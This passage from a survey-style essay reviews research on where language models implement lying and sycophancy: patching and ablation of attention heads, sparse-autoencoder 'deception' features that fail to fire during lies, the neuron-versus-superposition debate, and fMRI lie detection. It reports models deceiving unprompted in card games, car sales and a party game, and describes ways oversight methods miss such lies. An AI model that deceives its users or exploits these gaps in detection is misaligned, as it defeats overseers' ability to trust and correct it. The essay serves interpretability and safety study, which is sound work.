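Suppose a head adds 6 units along some direction when the model lies and 4 when it is honest, with an average of 5. During a lie, zero-ablation changes the 6 to 0, mean-ablation to 5, and patching from an honest run to 4. Zero-ablation removes the difference between lying and honesty, but also the 4 units that later layers receive in either case. Those layers may then fail because their input is unlike anything in training, much as HVC failed when Nif went quiet. Mean-ablation removes the difference but keeps the usual level. Patching tests whether the honest value is enough to change the answer.

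Patching and ablation can pick out different heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Patching identified heads that carry the user's opinion. But these heads may also serve other functions, so the researchers chose which heads to remove by ablating each one and measuring how much accuracy the model kept.

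An ablation also needs a control, since removing enough of any network will change its behaviour. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads. A stricter control chooses heads from the same layers, or heads with equally strong outputs.

The tests for side effects have to be sensitive too. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, point out that models can keep their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after losing 40% of their layers, even though they get steadily worse at predicting text. They suggest borrowing tests from neurology. They disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, gave it the naming and sentence-completion tests that doctors use after strokes, and used its errors to predict where a patient with similar errors would have brain damage. In about two thirds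 of conditions, the prediction resembled such patients' real lesions more than expected by chance. These tests measure language, however, and deception has no equally established clinical test.

### Heads that control instructed lies

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) was an early attempt to find where in a model lying happens. The researchers prompted Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 5,120 attention heads, either to be honest or to lie about simple statements that a smaller model could confidently classify as true or false. Getting it to lie consistently was surprisingly difficult, and worked best when they wrote the first words of its answer. With the best prompts, the model's accuracy was above 95% when told to be honest and below 5% when told to lie. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores below 5% must be working out the right answer and reversing it.

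Campbell and colleagues then copied the outputs of all the attention heads in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run, which raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find which heads mattered, they left out individual heads and tested the result on 50 science statements. Only 46 heads made any difference. Copying just those 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads, worked better than copying all the heads in the five layers. It also worked on other topics, but unevenly, as these accuracies show.

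| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 96% | 4% | 83% |
| Cities | 84% | 5% | 69% |
| Companies | 98% | 3% | 72% |
| Animals | 90% | 5% | 64% |
| Inventions | 81% | 20% | 40% |
| Chemical elements | 65% | 15% | 46% |

The patched model still answered most questions about inventions and elements incorrectly. With a different pair of prompts, patching the same heads restored accuracy to at least 89% on every topic. Patching in the other direction, from lying to honest, could make an honest model lie, but how well this worked depended on the prompt. Patching from one lying prompt lowered accuracy on companies from 98% to 9%, while patching from another lowered it only to 95%.

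It is less clear what the 46 heads carry. Campbell and colleagues did not compare them with 46 random heads. A more serious problem is that the heads may contain the answer rather than anything about honesty. If the honest run is about to answer "True", copying heads that contain "True" would correct the lie just as well. The researchers acknowledge that the signal they saw reverse inside the model could represent truth, intent or the answer word.

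Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, avoided this difficulty by using zero-ablation, which brings in nothing from an honest run. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Australia, and told it to lie. They then selected heads one at a time, each time adding the head whose removal, together with those already selected, reduced lying the most. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads brought false answers down to the rate of ordinary mistakes. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model called him a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

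They also traced when information moved between tokens. Chat models process a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the start of the answer. Information about the subject of the question reached these tokens around layer 10, and information from words such as "lie" reached them around layers 11 and 12. The combined result then reached the last token before the answer around layer 13. Silencing the neurons at the formatting tokens in the early and middle layers made the model tell the truth, but had much less effect when the model had been told to be truthful.

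This is a dissociation between lying and answering honestly, but it may only mean that the heads carry the instruction to lie, rather than produce the lie. A model that no longer receives the word "lie" will just answer the question. To test this, researchers could remove the same heads and ask for an answer in French or in rhyme. If the model ignored those requests too, the heads would be carrying instructions in general. Huan and colleagues checked for side effects on MMLU only when steering the model, not when removing heads.

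A model can lie on request without deciding whether to lie, keeping track of what anyone believes, or having anything to gain. These tests also leave out deception by omission and by misleading but true statements. If the important heads only pass on the instruction to lie, removing them might have no effect on a model that deceives without being told to. Campbell and colleagues call their setting a toy scenario.

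### Random heads, honest work and unprompted deception

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) added the missing control for instructed lying, a comparison with random heads. They copied the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A few heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answers, while the same number of random heads produced almost none. This is good evidence that instructed lying, at least in this model, depends on a small set of components.

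The evidence that the process is specific to lying is much weaker. Yang and colleagues measured the direction that separates true statements from false ones, layer by layer. It was the same in honest and lying runs at first, then gradually turned until the honest and lying directions were nearly opposite. But the direction that separates left from right turned similarly when the model had to describe a scene from another person's position. If the same heads are responsible for both, removing them to prevent lies would also damage the model's ability to take someone else's viewpoint.

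Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that removing certain attention heads made one model less truthful. Pandey ranked the heads in 12 models by how much their behavior differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between users' correct and incorrect beliefs. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings. Zeroing these shared heads increased sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey interprets this to mean that the heads signal that a statement is wrong, and that the model needs this signal to disagree with the user.

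Many of the heads that matter for instructed lying also matter for sycophancy, although the overlap ranged from 25% to 74% across seven models. An overseer who deleted heads because they were active during lies could therefore remove part of what keeps the model honest. The result in Gemma is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require finding other heads whose removal damages factual judgement but leaves resistance to pressure intact.

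The result also changed with model size. In a 70-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating the shared heads had no more effect than ablating random ones, although patching them still had a large effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other parts of a large model can do the same work. Retraining can also change behaviour without removing the heads. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of top heads shared between the two rankings fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

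In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four models that write out their reasoning into situations where deception would help them, without telling them to deceive. The situations included a bluffing card game, the sale of a defective used car and a salary negotiation. After each selected sentence of the reasoning, they generated 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. If that share suddenly rose by more than 30 percentage points at a sentence, they treated the model as having, in effect, committed to deception there.

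Merrill and Srivastava chose attention heads using only the card game, then replaced those heads' activations during the committing sentence with activations from an honest alternative. They chose from 8 heads (0.8% of the total) in one model to 128 (8.3%) in another. The patch cut the likelihood of the deceptive sentence by 46% to 75% in the card game and by 31% to 77% in the other four situations. Patching random heads usually cut it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in one model.

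The transfer is impressive, because bluffing at cards and hiding a car's defects have little vocabulary in common. It suggests that the models use some of the same components whenever they choose to deceive. However, the main measurement is the likelihood of one particular sentence, and a model that doesn't write that sentence may deceive with another. In a smaller behavioural test on one model, steering with the same heads reduced deception only from 63% to 52%. Some labels are also rough. A guide in a maze counted as deceptive whenever it recommended a move off the shortest route, even by honest mistake.

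### Relearning and self-repair

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception permanently and concluded that it is distributed. The experiment used DistilGPT-2, a very small model (82 million parameters), and 1,000 true and 1,000 deceptive statements written by GPT-4. Kapelko analyzed two layers with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each cycle removed up to 50 of the features with the highest "Deception Score" and then trained the model on deceptive statements alone. Over ten cycles, the score fell after each removal and recovered after each retraining.

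The retraining makes the result hard to interpret. If a surgeon removed the only tissue that stored a poem, and the patient then spent a week relearning the poem, her reciting it would not show that the original memory had been spread across her brain. Similarly, a model trained on false statements will learn to produce them, whichever of its parts produced them before. The experiment shows that the behaviour can be relearned, which matters to anyone who releases a model that others can retrain, but it does not show whether the deception was localized or distributed.

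The score itself is flawed because it divides a feature's highest activation on any deceptive statement by its average activation on true ones. For example, a feature that responds to the word "Paris" might reach 5 on ten of the thousand statements in each set and be 0 on the rest. Its maximum would be 5 and its average 0.05, so it would score about 100 for deception despite being equally active on truths and lies. The score also measures only the activity of features, not whether the model's answers are false.

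Kapelko also reported that the model got worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (lower is better) rising from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko took this as a sign that deception is entangled with general ability. But most of the damage happened during the retraining, and training a small model on a thousand deceptive statements could have caused it. Kapelko accepts that removing random features for comparison would have made the evidence stronger.

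Models can also compensate for a removed part while processing a single prompt, with no change to their weights. McGrath and colleagues named this the "Hydra effect" in 2023, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. For example, if an attention head contributes 3 points to the score of the correct next word, removing it may cause a later head to respond to the changed stream by contributing 2 points more than usual. The score then falls by only 1, so the removed head looks a third as important as it was.

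Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022 when they studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found backup heads that supply the name when the main ones are missing. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that later components only partly make up for a missing head, by an amount that varies between inputs. An ablation that has little effect is therefore poor evidence that a function is distributed. The function may depend on a few heads with a few backups, like the mouse's two copies of its plan. An experimenter would have to remove the heads and their backups together to find out.

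### Finding a fact and editing it

If an overseer finds where a model stores something, it seems natural to make changes there, and evidence from factual knowledge at first appeared to support this. Meng and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, which disrupts a model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, and then restores the normal activations piece by piece to see which piece brings back the right answer, Seattle. The middle layers mattered most, and changing the weights of a middle layer successfully made the model give a new answer.

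Hase and colleagues (2023) checked whether the tracing had identified the right place. For each fact, they compared how strongly a layer showed up in the tracing with how well editing that layer worked. The tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. The choice of layer alone, regardless of the fact, predicted success much better. They then redesigned the editing task to resemble the tracing more closely, but the choice of layer still mattered far more than the tracing result.

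An intervention can work well in a different place from where the information was. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model is answering, whereas editing changes weights. Because every layer adds to the same stream, changing the weights in one layer can override what another layer contributed.

Later work showed that a successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited part stored the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) optimised changes to the activations of selected attention heads and found that randomly chosen heads could work as well as heads picked out by a localization method. Edits can also change less than they appear to. Niu and colleagues found that edits to facts often failed to carry over to statements that used a synonym or reversed the original.

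The same caution applies to heads that appear to control lying. An overseer who wants to reduce deception would do better to try changing several parts of the model, including some chosen at random, and compare how much deception each change prevents in new situations and how much it reduces the model's ability to do honest tasks.

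## Whether single neurons or whole populations carry a concept

Removing part of a network shows what fails without it, but reveals little about what that part represented. Researchers can learn more by recording individual neurons and comparing their activity with what the animal or model is processing. In neuroscience, such recordings led to a long argument over whether one neuron can represent one person or object. Interpretability researchers were having a similar argument in late 2026.

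### Grandmother cells and concept cells

In 1967 the Polish neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" cells, each of which responds to one familiar person or thing. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin of MIT told his students a story about a surgeon who removes a patient's "mother cells" and then looks for grandmother cells. "Grandmother cell" became the common name for such a cell, usually used in ridicule.

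In 1972, the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a more careful version, which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. It held that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a single word can name. Seeing your grandmother in a red hat would then activate several such neurons rather than one reserved for that scene.

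In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings that seemed to support the idea of grandmother cells. Their eight patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find where the seizures began. While the patients looked at pictures, one neuron responded to seven different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of about 80 other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells because they respond to the person rather than to any particular image.

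The brain must have a great many such cells for each familiar person. The team recorded about a thousand units in a region with roughly a billion neurons. If a single neuron represented Aniston, the chance of recording it would be about one in a million, so the team would have been very unlikely to find the dozens of such cells it did if each person had only one.

A neuron that appears to respond to only one person may also respond to others. One of the neurons that fired for Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Experiments can miss such overlap because they test only a small share of the things a patient knows. Suppose a neuron responds to 1 in every 200 of those things, and the experimenters show pictures of 100 of them. The chance that it responds to none is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the chance that it responds to exactly one is about 30%. So among neurons of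 this kind that respond to anything in the session, more than three quarters would appear to respond to only one thing. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a neuron in this region might respond to between 50 and 150 different things, and that up to a few million neurons respond to each thing. Those neurons make up well under 1% of the region, so the representation is sparse, but it is far from localized in a few cells.

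### A face area or overlapping patterns

A similar dispute concerned larger areas of cortex. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to look for an area specialised for faces. In 12 of 15 people they found a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more strongly to faces than to common objects. It also responded more strongly to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands. These comparisons made it harder to attribute the result to simple visual features or to a general response to body parts.

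In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues challenged the idea of a dedicated area. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, shoes and other objects, and divided each person's scans into two halves. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the activity pattern for shoes in one half was more like the pattern for shoes in the other half than the pattern for chairs. About 96% of comparisons were correct. Accuracy barely fell when they left out the places that responded most strongly to the categories being compared. So information about faces was available outside the face area, and patterns within that area also differed between kinds of non-face objects.

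These findings are compatible, because one is about where the response is strongest and the other is about where there is any information at all. But a brain area can contain information that the brain doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Grootswagers and others could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. They also cite lesion, drug and stimulation studies showing that face-selective neurons contribute to seeing faces, so the brain does use the information in Kanwisher's area.

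Face perception is localized in the brain's face areas, but within those areas the code for a particular face is distributed across many neurons. Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded about 200 neurons in monkeys and reported in 2017 that each neuron's firing tracked one direction in a 50-dimensional description of faces. No neuron stood for any one face, but they could reconstruct the face a monkey had seen from the group's combined activity.

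### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of things rather than to one thing. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues studied this "mixed selectivity" in 2013, using recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then do one of two memory tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, an observer could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.

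Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. In an invented example, an animal sees a circle or a square and has to do task A or task B.

| Task | Shape | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circle | Fires | Fires |
| A | Square | Silent | Silent |
| B | Circle | Fires | Silent |
| B | Square | Silent | Fires |

Each of the two neurons fires half the time in both tasks, so someone who recorded them one at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with the task. Together they identify the task perfectly, because in task A both fire or both stay silent, while in task B exactly one fires at a time.

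A single direction across these two neurons can't separate the tasks either, because no weighted sum puts both rows for task A on one side of a threshold and both rows for task B on the other. Adding a third neuron that fires only for a circle in task A solves the problem. If 1 means firing and 0 means silence, neuron 1 plus neuron 2 minus twice neuron 3 equals 0 in task A and 1 in task B. Mixed neurons like this make it easy for later neurons to read out many different combinations. They also appear to matter for performance, because Rigotti and colleagues found that the variety of patterns in the population collapsed when the monkeys made mistakes.

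### Measuring how spread out a code is

Researchers can put a number on the difference between a one-neuron code and a spread-out one. If a direction gives neuron *i* the weight *wᵢ*, its participation ratio is

PR = (Σ *wᵢ*²)² / Σ *wᵢ*⁴.

For the weights (2, 0, 0, 0), the squares add up to 4 and the fourth powers to 16, so the ratio is 4² / 16 = 1. For (1, 1, 1, 1), both sums are 4, so the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. A code that uses *n* neurons equally has a ratio of *n*, whatever the size of the weights. Uneven codes fall in between. For example, (3, 1, 1, 1) gives 12² / 84, or about 1.7.

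A low ratio can be misleading. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 10 and another 10,000 neurons have weights of 0.1 each. The squares add up to 200 and the fourth powers to 10,001, so the ratio is 200²/10,001, or about 4. Yet the 10,000 weak neurons carry half of the total squared weight, which silencing the strong neuron would leave untouched. The ratio is meaningful for neurons but not for the entries of the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream without changing the model's output.

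### More concepts than neurons

Neurons that match a clear concept seem to be rare in large language models (Anthropic, 2022). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The same article made superposition a leading theory, and it would explain these neurons. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions that are exactly perpendicular, but can hold far more that are nearly so.

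To see why, pick *N* directions at random and scale each to length 1. The overlap of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The chance that a given pair's overlap is above ε or below −ε is at most 2*e*^(−*d*ε²/2). There are about *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number that overlap this much is below *N*²*e*^(−*d*ε²/2). That is less than 1 as long as *N* is smaller than *e*^(*d*ε²/4), so some choice of *N* directions must have no such pairs.

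The number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *d*. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. If we allow overlaps of up to 0.1, meaning angles within about six degrees of a right angle, the formula guarantees room for about 28,000 directions. The 70-billion-parameter version has twice as many dimensions, 8,192, which squares the guaranteed number to nearly 800 million.

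Superposition causes interference between concepts. Suppose *k* concepts are active at strength 1 in a stream with *d* entries, and the model reads the strength of another concept that is absent. Each active concept contributes a small overlap, so the reading is typically around √(*k*/*d*) rather than 0. In a stream with 4,096 entries, 40 active concepts produce a false reading of about 0.1, which later layers can ignore. A thousand produce about 0.5, half as strong as a real signal. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored concepts are active at once.

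Interference also makes a model's weights harder to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two concepts that never occur together can still have a large weight between them because their directions overlap. For example, an auditor might find a strong connection from "the supervisor is away" to "hide the error" and conclude that the model had learned a rule, even though the connection never affected anything the model wrote.

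*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. If one concept adds (1, 1) to a pair of neurons and another adds (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are exactly perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that the stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

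### What sparse autoencoders recover

If a model does store overlapping concepts, someone who wants to read them has to separate them first. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. It turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of which are zero. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *x̂*. In the basic design, training minimises

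‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*fⱼ*|,

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers then usually ask a language model to label each feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly.

The method became popular because the features were much easier to understand than neurons. In a small model that Anthropic's Trenton Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, features scored far higher than neurons for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

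But a feature can be easy to understand without being something the model uses. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to Hu and colleagues, autoencoders trained independently on the same activations can also find different individual features, although together the features cover a reproducible set of directions. If a "deception" feature appears in one training run but not the next, an overseer has no obvious reason to trust either result.

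The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. According to the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of rap lyrics about interpretability research, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and steering concepts.

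DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features with labels related to deception. They gave models the transcript of a party game in which the model was secretly the leader of one team, and the other players demanded to know which team it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only a handful of trials. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the features they expected to see, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

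They then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the Slugmaster. The same technique, applied to a feature for bananas, did stop the model from mentioning them.

The difference between bananas and lies may explain the failure. Labellers name a feature after the texts that activate it, so a feature that is active in stories about betrayal will get a label about betrayal. But a model that falsely writes "I am a Snail" is not writing about betrayal, and a feature for the topic of deception may have no connection with the act of deceiving. The result therefore shows that these labels are unreliable for detecting lies, but the model may still have a feature or direction that tracks its own lies.

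DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a different test, using 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall pattern separated responses where the model made the trade from those where it refused. However, the features that differed most had labels like "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation". They may have distinguished text about making a trade from text about declining one, which would help little in finding deception elsewhere.

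### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

The case for autoencoders depends on the belief that neurons are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this belief is mostly wrong. He had helped establish the evidence he now rejects, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a combination that seemed arbitrary. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had also found a car concept that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later. When he looked again, he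 found that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining hard-to-interpret neurons to InceptionV1's design. When he trained versions with ordinary later improvements, between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories rather than the mixes of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had several car neurons.

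For language models, he counts each neuron's two "poles" separately. A neuron's activation in current models can be positive or negative, and a negative activation subtracts the neuron's pattern from the stream instead of adding it. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

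Much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% may come from the change in method. The earlier project studied GPT-2, a much older model, and scored how well automatically written descriptions predicted each neuron's activity. Cammarata acknowledges that the new estimate depends on what counts as one job, and says that it changes with the treatment of weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He regards such cases as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The connection is clear to someone who knows this history, but a person who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. An overseer who used it to detect "diy" would also get alarms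 for other things.

### How well the claim has held up

Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with more detailed evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single kind of role or one that greatly outweighed the others, though some were polysemantic, with no dominant role.

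They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description like "mentions of Colorado" rules out almost any random passage. In a harder test, a model simulated the neuron's activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

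Other groups had been reaching similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible. In both cases it added "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

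Some older evidence, however, favors populations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, directions spanning many neurons gave more complete and easily understood explanations than single neurons did. But this hardly refutes Cammarata, who thinks the design of such early networks caused much of the trouble with single neurons.

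The most direct check so far concerns sparsity. In the November post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000 because the larger models have far more neurons. inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active block of the Qwen model untouched. Counting that block, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Outsiders have not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one job, though inneratom-ai plans to study it.

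Established researchers gave the essay a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may conflict less than they seem to, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

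Directions have this difficulty too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these directions by training, so they show what a model can be made to do, and the model may never use them by itself. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a direction has one fixed meaning.

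### What readable neurons would mean for deception

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has a role people can understand, there may be no neuron for deception. Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions. One neuron fires when the model represents the true answer as yes, and another fires when the model is about to answer yes. As in the two-task example, the two neurons either both fire or both stay silent when the model is honest, and only one fires when the model lies. If half of the true answers are yes, each neuron fires equally often during lies and honest answers, so neither can reveal a lie by itself, but an overseer who compares the two will catch every lie.

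Readable neurons would therefore help most if deception is assembled from general abilities. Facts may offer a precedent, because they can be distributed across many neurons and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. The same might be true of a lie, although it would be harder to recognise because the overseer would have to notice a mismatch between neurons that look harmless individually. True but misleading answers would be even harder to recognise, because they would match what the model represents as true.

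The neuron results also leave out attention heads, a few of which control many instructed lies. A complete catalogue of neurons would not explain what those heads do. Qwen3-32B also has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles are not understood, that leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000. These could include many that are involved in deception, though there is no reason to think that deception is concentrated there.

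A description may also be accurate on ordinary text but fail in the situations that matter. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. The recordings from epilepsy patients had the same limitation, because a neuron that fires for only one person in a set of 100 pictures may also fire for many pictures that the patient wasn't shown. Strategic deception is presumably rare in the texts that researchers use to describe neurons, so it would contribute little to any neuron's description.

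In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been deliberately trained into a model. Classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detection, though, which suggests using them to detect harmful text and using neurons to investigate why a text was flagged.

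## What brain scanning found when it looked for lying

Neuroscientists have also looked for deception by scanning people's brains while they lie. The polygraph, the traditional lie detector, measures signs of arousal such as sweating and a raised heart rate, which an honest but nervous person may also show. Brain scans seemed likely to detect the mental work of deceiving instead. Most experimenters used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen separately in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

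### Subtracting truth from lies

In the standard experiment, people lie in response to some questions and answer others truthfully. The researchers then subtract the average brain activity during truthful answers from the average during lies. In one of the earliest studies, researchers gave people two playing cards and told them to deny having one and admit having the other. Andrew Kozel and colleagues instead staged a mock theft. Each person took either a ring or a watch, hid it in a locker, and then denied having taken either object, so the denial was a lie about one and true about the other.

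The subtraction cancels whatever lies and truthful answers have in common, such as reading the question and pressing a button. If a region's signal averages 102 during lies and 101 during truthful answers, the remaining 1 must come from something that differs between them. That could be deception or any other difference the experiment happened to create.

Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) pooled the published results in *fMRI Lie Detection*. They found 23 suitable studies, with 28 comparisons of lies and truth and 321 activation peaks, the points where the difference was strongest. They treated each peak as a blurred spot, because its exact position is uncertain, and looked for places where the spots overlapped more than they would by chance. They found this overlap in parts of the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, the lower parietal cortex further back, and the anterior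 insula, a fold hidden beneath the side of the brain.

But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. Some studies may have missed a region because they scanned few people or used a different task, so a region's absence from some results doesn't prove that people can lie without it. Still, the evidence for a lying area is much weaker than the evidence for a face area, which Kanwisher and her colleagues found in most of the people they scanned.

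*Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021), a larger meta-analysis of 45 studies, found seven clusters, again in frontal and parietal cortex and the insula. But it defined deception loosely and included some experiments in which people judged other people's lies rather than lying themselves.

Many of these regions are also involved in other tasks. According to Meier and colleagues, Christ and others found in 2009 that 10 of 13 regions linked to deception were also linked to executive control, the set of abilities people use to manage their own thoughts and actions. Lying would draw on these abilities because a liar has to keep the truth in mind while making up something else, hold back the true answer, and switch between lying and honesty as the questions change.

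If those demands explain the difference between lies and truth, making it harder to tell the truth should shrink the difference. Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, had people answer general-knowledge questions truthfully or falsely while memorising a growing list of words. People were generally faster when telling the truth, but not when the list was longest. A scanner that detects effort would therefore have trouble telling a liar from an honest person struggling to remember something.

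### What else differs between a lie and the truth

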